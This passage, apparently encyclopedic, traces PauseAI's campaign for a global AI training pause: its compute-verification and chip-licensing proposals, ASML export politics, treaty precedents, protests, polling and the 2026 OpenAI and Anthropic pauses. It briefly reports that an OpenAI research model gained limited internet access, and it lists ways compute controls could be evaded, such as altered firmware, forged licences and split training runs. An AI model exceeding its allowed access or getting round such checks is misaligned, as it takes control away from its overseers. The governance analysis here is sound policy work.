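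Asked whether he would shut down TSMC and ASML, Meindertsma said he would rather monitor the supply chain closely and formally supervise whoever buys the chips. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, the AI researcher David Krueger proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them, so that nobody has to choose between mass surveillance and letting terrorists use AI to make biological weapons. Meindertsma's approach would burden people who use chips for other purposes far less, but it would need inspectors indefinitely.

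PauseAI notes that ASML can disable its machines remotely, mainly in case China invades Taiwan, and infers that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". But disabling the machines would also stop production of advanced chips for phones and laptops, and it would not stop the AI chips already in data centres from running.

To find those chips, PauseAI takes ten verification methods from earlier research. Satellites can detect a data centre by its appearance and heat, unless the owner camouflages it or builds underground. High electricity use can also reveal one, but other industries use a lot of power. Customs records miss chips made domestically, and privacy law may restrict access to bank records. Inspectors could learn much more inside data centres, chip factories and AI companies, and whistleblowers could help if the law protected them. Chips could also report their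 location or workload, though an owner might fake the location or alter the firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. The most revealing methods therefore need the consent of the suspected state.

### The Pause Button paper

PauseAI's page came out of a project at the 2025 AI Safety Camp, a research programme that also sponsored a much longer paper. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes how governments could prevent training runs above a compute limit. Meindertsma is seventh of the eight authors and the only one listed under PauseAI. Farhan Shafiq led the project. The paper is the most detailed account of enforcement with Meindertsma's name on it, but it does not identify his contribution.

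The paper has three "intervention points". Technical measures build limits into the hardware. Traceability measures track chips and the machines that make them, and require cloud companies to check their customers as banks do. Regulatory measures limit exports and production, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that each needs rules, enforcement and a way to check compliance. They took most of their eleven mechanisms from earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

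The technical measures differ greatly in how soon anyone could use them:

| Measure | How it would work | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor processor | A sealed second processor watches everything the AI chip does | Several years of research | Does not exist yet |
| FLOP cap | The chip stops at a set amount of computation | Several years of research | Developers can split one run into many small ones |
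| Offline licence | The chip needs a new licence after using up its allowance | Within a year | Owners may forge licences or alter the firmware |
| Fixed set | Only a limited number of chips can communicate quickly | Under a year | Developers can train across separate clusters |
| Model locking | The chip encrypts the trained model until a regulator releases the key | One to five years | Does not stop misuse by the developer |

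The offline licence comes closest to a pause button, because a regulator can halt training by refusing to renew it. The regulator gives each chip an allowance of FLOP, and the chip counts what it uses. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the regulator issues another. This works without an internet connection. However, the version that could be deployed quickly relies on firmware, which a well-funded developer or a state might be able to alter, and the tamper-resistant version needs new hardware.

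Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge such problems. They cite work by Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity between chips, and they call the long-term value of fixed sets "increasingly questionable". They do not assume that the political will exists, and they say that much of the technology is unfinished. They set out to establish what a pause would take and succeed, but a government that wanted a pause next year could use only the weaker half of the options in the table.

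### A threshold that ages

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would need 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 6<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. After three years that is about 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than half a percent of PauseAI's limit, so a regulator who had not lowered the limit would miss the training run.

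To keep catching that capability, the regulator would have to divide the limit by six every year. After about five years, the limit would be close to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, the lowest threshold that Scholefield and colleagues found in proposals for international agreements. The other main thresholds they compared were 10<sup>23</sup>, 10<sup>24</sup> and PauseAI's 10<sup>25</sup>. The compute needed for a given capability would fall a thousandfold in under four years, so PauseAI's "long term" measures against training that needs little compute could become urgent soon. The sixfold figure is an average, though, and the compute needed for some capabilities will fall more slowly.

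In the TIME essay, Barten and Meindertsma had already asked for a limit that falls as methods improve, but the October 2024 proposal has no procedure for lowering it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that would use broad tests of ability to measure how much less computation a given level of performance now takes. The draft treaty in MIRI's *Summary* allows quicker changes. A technical body updates the thresholds, and in an emergency its director-general can change the key ones for up to thirty days before the governing council has to approve.

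In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. They would have fallen below the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which was 10<sup>26</sup>. PauseAI's limit is ten times lower and might have covered them. Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, so regulators would need the companies' records or reports from the chips. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which supports Meindertsma's choice to target it.

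### Amsterdam and Brussels

On 13 December 2025, about 25 people protested in Amsterdam against ASML's sales to companies developing superintelligence. PauseAI wanted the Dutch government to make ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium through binding agreements, accept verification by an independent commission and require the same of their own customers. The last condition matters most because ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC, not to OpenAI. TSMC would have to impose the terms on Nvidia, and Nvidia on the AI companies.

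PauseAI pointed out that ASML already refuses to sell its best machines to China and Russia. Those refusals keep technology from the West's rivals, whereas PauseAI was asking the Dutch government to threaten chipmakers in friendly countries.

In February 2026, PauseAI's British branch organised a training weekend in Brussels on behalf of the global organisation. According to PauseAI UK, the weekend ended with a public conference in the European Parliament, where speakers included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led work on the EU's AI Act. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that Maxime Fournes told the meeting ASML and Zeiss already gave Europe leverage. A few days earlier, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Fournes replied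 that countries had built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and that American administrations change.

Several members of the Parliament shared his fears, and Saskia Bricmont said momentum towards a moratorium was growing. PauseAI does not report that any of them promised to restrict ASML's exports. About 100 people then demonstrated outside. PauseAI asked the EU to open negotiations on a pause "beyond the current state of the art". This demand is much easier to meet than a return to GPT-4's level, because it would leave every existing model in use.

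Meindertsma does not appear in PauseAI's accounts of either event. He had argued publicly for supervising chips and helped write the paper, but by then Fournes was speaking for the organisation. Other campaigners had also taken up the demand. In August 2026 WeMove Europe's *AI voor mensen, niet voor techmiljardairs!* (2026) petitioned the EU to lead a temporary pause on dangerous systems until companies could prove to independent inspectors that the systems were safe.

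### Who controls the machines

Fournes called ASML European leverage, but the Dutch government, not the EU, issues the export licences. The United States also has influence, because its export rules can cover foreign machines that contain American parts. It restricted chip exports in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023. If the Dutch government wanted to use ASML for a pause, it would probably have to act against American wishes.

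It would also face opposition from ASML. Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*, reported that the company's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had called the American-led export bans "economically motivated" and warned that Europe's leading companies might leave without enough support. The existing controls already cause disputes over what they should cover. Dutch broadcasters reported in December 2025 that ASML had supplied parts to Chinese customers, including a subsidiary of a state defence group. Van der Lugt (2025), in *ASML deserved better*, objected that the broadcasters had not established which parts these were or which systems they were for. An inspector enforcing a pause would need to know both for every shipment.

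In 2026, Barten and Kritika Maheshwari proposed in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant that ASML sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Their main target was Elon Musk's planned chip venture, Terafab. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, replied that only international agreements can meaningfully restrain AI. PauseAI also wants such an agreement, so the dispute is over whether restricting one company's exports can help bring it about.

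Export controls have slowed China's chip industry without stopping it. PauseAI reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make advanced chips with older machines, but too many are faulty. According to EurAsian Times (2026), China built a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, using former ASML engineers and parts from older machines, and aims to make advanced chips with it by 2027. If that works, ASML will lose its monopoly within a few years of PauseAI's first protest about it. Unlike Dutch export licences, a treaty that included China could cover Chinese-made machines.

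Rival governments would also have to trust the inspections. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that a pause would fail because frontier capability can't be verified. Its example is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and the company noted that people could reproduce the flaw behind the order in rival systems. PauseAI's plan partly avoids this objection because inspectors would count chips instead of measuring what a model can do. But each improvement in algorithms makes the number of chips a worse guide to capability, so the objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts.

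MIRI's researchers are more confident about the technology. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) judge that their proposed treaty, which also relies on FLOP limits and chip tracking, would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They add that AI progress could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

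### Precedents and rival treaties

Meindertsma points to earlier bans as evidence that such will can appear. The Montreal Protocol ended the production of CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer. According to PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause*, the protocol covered all 197 countries and cut emissions of ozone-depleting substances by more than 99 percent from their 1986 level. CFCs were profitable and in everyday use, so the protocol shows that governments sometimes ban such products. But manufacturers could switch to substitutes, and no country expected CFCs to bring it military dominance.

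Meindertsma's other example, the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, took effect before armies relied on them, so it is a good precedent for acting early but a poor one for banning something already in use. PauseAI also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

The closest precedent is nuclear arms control, and Meindertsma modeled his proposed agency on the nuclear inspectorate. Al Ramiah and colleagues count 191 states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and credit inspectors with uncovering undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran. They acknowledge that North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and that the system has not prevented all proliferation. The world has so far survived the spread of nuclear weapons to a few more states, but on Meindertsma's account a single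 failure with superintelligence could be fatal, so his treaty would have to work better than the nuclear one. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* adds that enforcement is expensive for the countries that do it because AI is useful for programming and drug discovery, whereas companies were not selling nuclear weapons for profit during the Cold War.

The October 2024 proposal includes no penalty for a state that breaks the treaty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's treaty, Aaron Scher considers sanctions and even the destruction of infrastructure. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer cutting off violators' access to chips and components, which would hurt most countries but do less to one that makes its own.

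Barten's conditional treaty would initially require less. As proposed in a paper by Scholefield and colleagues, it would let developers train above a compute threshold under strict oversight, with audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. The institutes would rely on tests that the paper describes as immature, and Britain's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. PauseAI's treaty also relies on such tests, but mainly for deployment.

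Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil would allow training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP only in a single international laboratory. This laboratory resembles the organisation that Meindertsma described to Greenberg as probably much safer than competing companies. Inspectors would have only one legal site to monitor for the largest runs, but they would still have to look for secret runs everywhere else.

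### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government had agreed to any of these treaties. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

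Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Guterres asked for the kind of international oversight PauseAI wants, but not for a halt to training.

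## Protests, public messaging and the organisation (2023 to 2026)

Governments will not negotiate a treaty they do not want, so Meindertsma first tried to change their minds through street protests. He told Clearer Thinking in April 2024 that journalists cover protests and people share them on social media, which gets others talking and shapes how the public sees the subject. He hoped politicians would then follow. He said protests had made other subjects better known, though he gave no example. In its guide *Organizing a protest*, PauseAI tells volunteers to get as much media attention as possible and to send journalists a press release a day or two beforehand.

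### The protests

Meindertsma pitched the Brussels protest of 23 May 2023 to a reporter as probably the first anti-AI protest in the world, but PauseAI lists an earlier one that began outside Google DeepMind's London office on 19 May and another at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, recalled that he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, were the only people at the first British protest.

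On 21 October 2023 volunteers protested in seven places in six countries, including San Francisco, London and The Hague. PauseAI had advertised the event in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. Such protests were small at the time, and six months later Meindertsma estimated that PauseAI's largest had drawn maybe 20 people. On 1 November volunteers went to Bletchley Park, where Britain was hosting the first international AI safety summit. Governments there signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Meindertsma considered it a small first step and wanted binding treaties.

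PauseAI protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 12 February 2024, partly because the company had changed a policy that prohibited military use of its models. On 13 May it coordinated protests in thirteen countries, from Brazil to Norway, ahead of the AI summit in Seoul. Meindertsma said that only the people attending the summit had the power to stop the race. Some protesters in San Francisco used placards to tell OpenAI's employees to quit and trust their conscience.

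PauseAI organised a larger international protest for the Paris summit of February 2025, and people in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo joined. In June it held its biggest protest up to then outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking safety commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. PauseAI UK also persuaded about 60 politicians to sign an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

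Attendance rose sharply in 2026. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people on a march on 28 February from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. The marchers demanded that the chief executives of leading AI companies publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days. Campaigners then demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September.

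The size of the next march is less certain. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put attendance at PauseAI's rally on 21 November at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported only that hundreds had marched in London that weekend. "Hundreds" is the safer description because Anadolu interviewed people on the march, whereas Mills mentioned the number two weeks later in an article about a different protest.

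### From coverage to voters

By April 2024 the first step in Meindertsma's theory was already failing. He told Greenberg that journalists had covered the early protests well but hardly covered the later ones, and he worried that the story of people wanting to pause AI would become boring. PauseAI, which then had about 800 people on its Discord server, was therefore concentrating on recruitment. Many of the protesters were software or AI engineers, and he wanted a more varied group.

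PauseAI's current leaders rely less on novelty. They describe a hypothetical member of the European Parliament who finds a briefing about AI convincing but does nothing because none of her voters write to her about it. Saskia Bricmont gave them a real case in Brussels when she agreed with their position but asked for more public support. They think a protest is useful even if no newspaper reports it, because it shows politicians how many voters care.

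The sociologist Charles Tilly thought politicians judge movements by their worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, and PauseAI uses his list. PauseAI also gives supporters a tool for emailing a representative in under a minute. The tool helps it show numbers, but such a quick email is weak evidence of commitment.

PauseAI's leaders also expected that a sudden event would one day bring in far more people than ordinary recruitment could, and that only an existing organisation could make use of them. The events of September 2026 fit this prediction well. Miller told Foot that the campaign had grown steadily for three years, "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". But the trigger was a resignation at Anthropic, which PauseAI had not caused. The surge is evidence that it was useful to have a campaign ready, but it gives little indication of whether three years of protests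 had changed anyone's mind.

### The foundation and its chapters

Meindertsma started PauseAI as a Discord server. Volunteers who met there held weekly calls, and some founded national groups, which could collapse when one or two people became busy or moved away. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, its legal entity, the Dutch foundation Stichting PauseAI, dates from 13 February 2024, the day after the OpenAI protest, and has the tax status of a charity. Meindertsma chairs its board, Michiel van den Ingh is treasurer and Otto Barten, his co-author in TIME, is secretary. The foundation pays only their expenses.

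Until late 2025 a leadership group of around twenty people set PauseAI's direction, with different members attending different meetings. In December a small paid team under Maxime Fournes replaced this group. Fournes had worked in deep learning for about ten years and then spent two years building PauseAI France without pay. The chapters now form a federation. Each runs its own campaigns but must accept a common mission, message and code of conduct, and the global organisation can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name.

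By mid-2026 PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. The French chapter had more than a hundred paying members and its own employees. The German chapter had briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag and collected signatures from 152 professors on a statement supporting "red lines" for AI.

PauseAI operated on less than $600,000 in its first three years, or about $200,000 a year, raised from donations, grants and merchandise. The new executive team needs at least $300,000 a year, so becoming professional has made the organisation harder to sustain. In June 2026 it said its money would run out in October. The British chapter marched in November, but that does not show how the global office fared. Fournes was asking for funding when he said he was more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and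 effective movement within two years, and the forecast remains untested.

### PauseAI US and StopAI

PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore leads, is a separate organisation with its own strategy. People confuse the two because they share a name and because PauseAI lists Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters. When the global organisation appealed for funds in 2026, one critic objected that nobody could judge it without knowing what the American group had done, and said its brief statement that the two were distinct was not enough. A PauseAI employee promised a fuller account of their shared history.

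The movement has also divided over tactics. Wired titled Matt Reynolds's 2024 report on it *Protesters Are Fighting to Stop AI, but They're Split on How to Do It*. StopAI, founded in 2024 in Oakland, California, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI keeps to peaceful protest. It fears that violent or illegal factions would destroy its legitimacy, and refuses to work with groups it expects to encourage violence.

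Events at StopAI in late 2025 help explain why. The group expelled a co-founder who, according to one of its leaders, had punched that leader in an argument about the organisation. The co-founder disappeared days later. StopAI warned the police and OpenAI that he might attack the company, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed. StopAI acted responsibly in giving the warning, but the lockdown drew the kind of attention that PauseAI wants to avoid.

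Blockades have one advantage over small, orderly protests under Meindertsma's original theory, because arrests are more newsworthy. PauseAI has given up that advantage in the hope of looking like a movement that ordinary voters could join.

### Self-censorship, polls and expert estimates

PauseAI thinks many people who fear AI censor themselves because they assume few others agree. It also thinks each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. Fournes, who once worked in finance, compares politicians to fund managers, who copy one another even when they privately disagree because a manager who loses money alone is ruined, while one who loses money along with everyone else keeps his clients.

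Meindertsma cites polls and experts' estimates that suggest concern about AI is common. He told Greenberg that about 70 percent of the public supported slowing AI down and about 60 percent supported banning superintelligence. The second figure matches a British poll by YouGov and the campaign group ControlAI. According to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), 60 percent of respondents endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74 percent thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities. Neither question was about slowing AI down, so the poll doesn't confirm his 70 percent figure.

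His expert figures are weaker evidence that concern is mainstream. The 14 percent average that Corporate Crime Reporter repeated in its 2025 interview with him comes from the survey whose median was 5 percent. PauseAI chose whose estimates to collect for its list of p(doom) values, so the list can show that respected researchers are worried but not how common their view is.

Later American polls support his view of public opinion. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

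Greenberg objected that politicians might discount such surveys because voters' daily concerns are health care, their children's education and the disputes that divide the parties. Meindertsma answered, "I think you're probably right." The 2026 polls do not settle the question, because a person can be very concerned about AI and still vote on other issues.

### Extinction or jobs

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of extinction is part of the problem. They also fear extreme risks, but think campaigners should mobilise people through harms closer to their daily lives. In their June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, an explanation also found in PauseAI's essay on psychology, and add that people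 underestimate exponential growth.

They tested this in October 2025 on 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Each person saw a given message about 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18), so each message was shown roughly 3,500 times in total. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

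Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children came second, and those about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking is good evidence of which of these messages Americans preferred, but weaker evidence of what makes people act, because choosing a sentence in a survey takes little effort and a message that ranks last can still persuade some people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental-health average. In the focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

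A campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI Global considering this question came to the opposite conclusion. At first the campaigner expected people who joined for any reason to come round to the extinction argument, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But these people were harder to recruit than expected. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The campaigner now wants PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it does, including protests about narrower issues. The DeepMind protest, for instance, was about broken commitments, but the signs, speeches and a comic sketch all presented extinction as a main reason to care.

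This is one person's account of a few attempts, but it covers whether anyone joined, which the survey could not measure. Both findings may be right, because a message about jobs can appeal to more people without bringing them into an organisation whose main concern is extinction.

The surge of September 2026 counts against the strongest version of the paper's claim, because people joined in large numbers after a warning about extinction. But they were responding to dramatic news about an insider, which a list of written messages can't reproduce. PauseAI now combines the two kinds of message in its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job", which starts with employment and moves on to catastrophic risk. In France, the campaign led to three simultaneous demonstrations and an estimated 1,000 emails to decision-makers.

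### Effective altruists and critics of present harms

PauseAI has recruited from the beginning among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In its advertisement for the October 2023 protest, PauseAI told them that attending was "not fungible with money or intellectual support". Some supporters thought that effective altruists who stayed away were put off less by any argument than by a sense that serious people in their movement did not protest.

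The disagreement is also about strategy. PauseAI's leaders complain that many people in AI safety see little value in winning over the public and prefer research or private briefings for politicians. Meindertsma told Greenberg that there should be more of all these approaches, and that his main reason for wanting a pause was to give safety researchers more time.

Other criticism comes from people who campaign against AI's present harms. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, in *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026), calls the alarm after Coxon's resignation hysteria and argues that the risks critics had warned about for years were already part of many people's daily lives. In *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence*, published by the Belgian news site Apache, Walraven (2026) argues that attention to hypothetical risks makes people lose sight of actual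 harm. Both direct much of their suspicion at AI companies that predict disaster while building the technology.

That suspicion fits PauseAI poorly, since it wants to stop those companies from training their next models. The complaint about attention fits better. Meindertsma told Greenberg that existing systems already posed risks, but that he was mostly interested in the risks of future systems because they were so much more catastrophic. This focus takes attention from present harms only if the two causes compete for it, and neither critic shows that they do.

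The London march of February 2026 was an attempt to combine them. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with present harms, and Fournes told the crowd outside DeepMind, "We do not agree on everything." Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* described the mixture of motives as both a challenge and an opportunity. PauseAI reports that in the discussion afterwards, people who had come because of present harms also came to agree on a pause, though PauseAI had an interest in seeing it that way.

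By the end of the year the two groups were leading separate marches in London. Pull the Plug marched with the climate group Extinction Rebellion on 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI's march. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres among its concerns and does not mention extinction. PauseAI's leaders are wary of general anti-AI feeling, which they think could distract the movement from its purpose.

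Other groups in the United States have taken up a similar demand. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) covered a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters in October, part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners such as National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement, but does not list PauseAI.

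### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In autumn 2026 two of the companies that PauseAI had campaigned against paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the pause and its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better.

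Two companies have now paused voluntarily, so Meindertsma's 2025 remark that nobody could expect this was too strong. His reason, that companies fear falling behind rivals, may still explain why the pauses were so short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

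Neither pause was the kind Meindertsma wants, because OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to stop and resume, and their rivals could carry on. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had come closer to the February marchers' demand when it said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, but it did not ask governments to impose a pause.

Meindertsma is not known to have reacted publicly to either pause, and no known evidence connects the pauses to PauseAI. OpenAI's began five days after the Downing Street protest, and Amodei made his announcement nine days after the November march. But OpenAI was responding to its own model's behaviour, and Amodei cited security and alignment as his reasons and said that no incident had prompted the delay.
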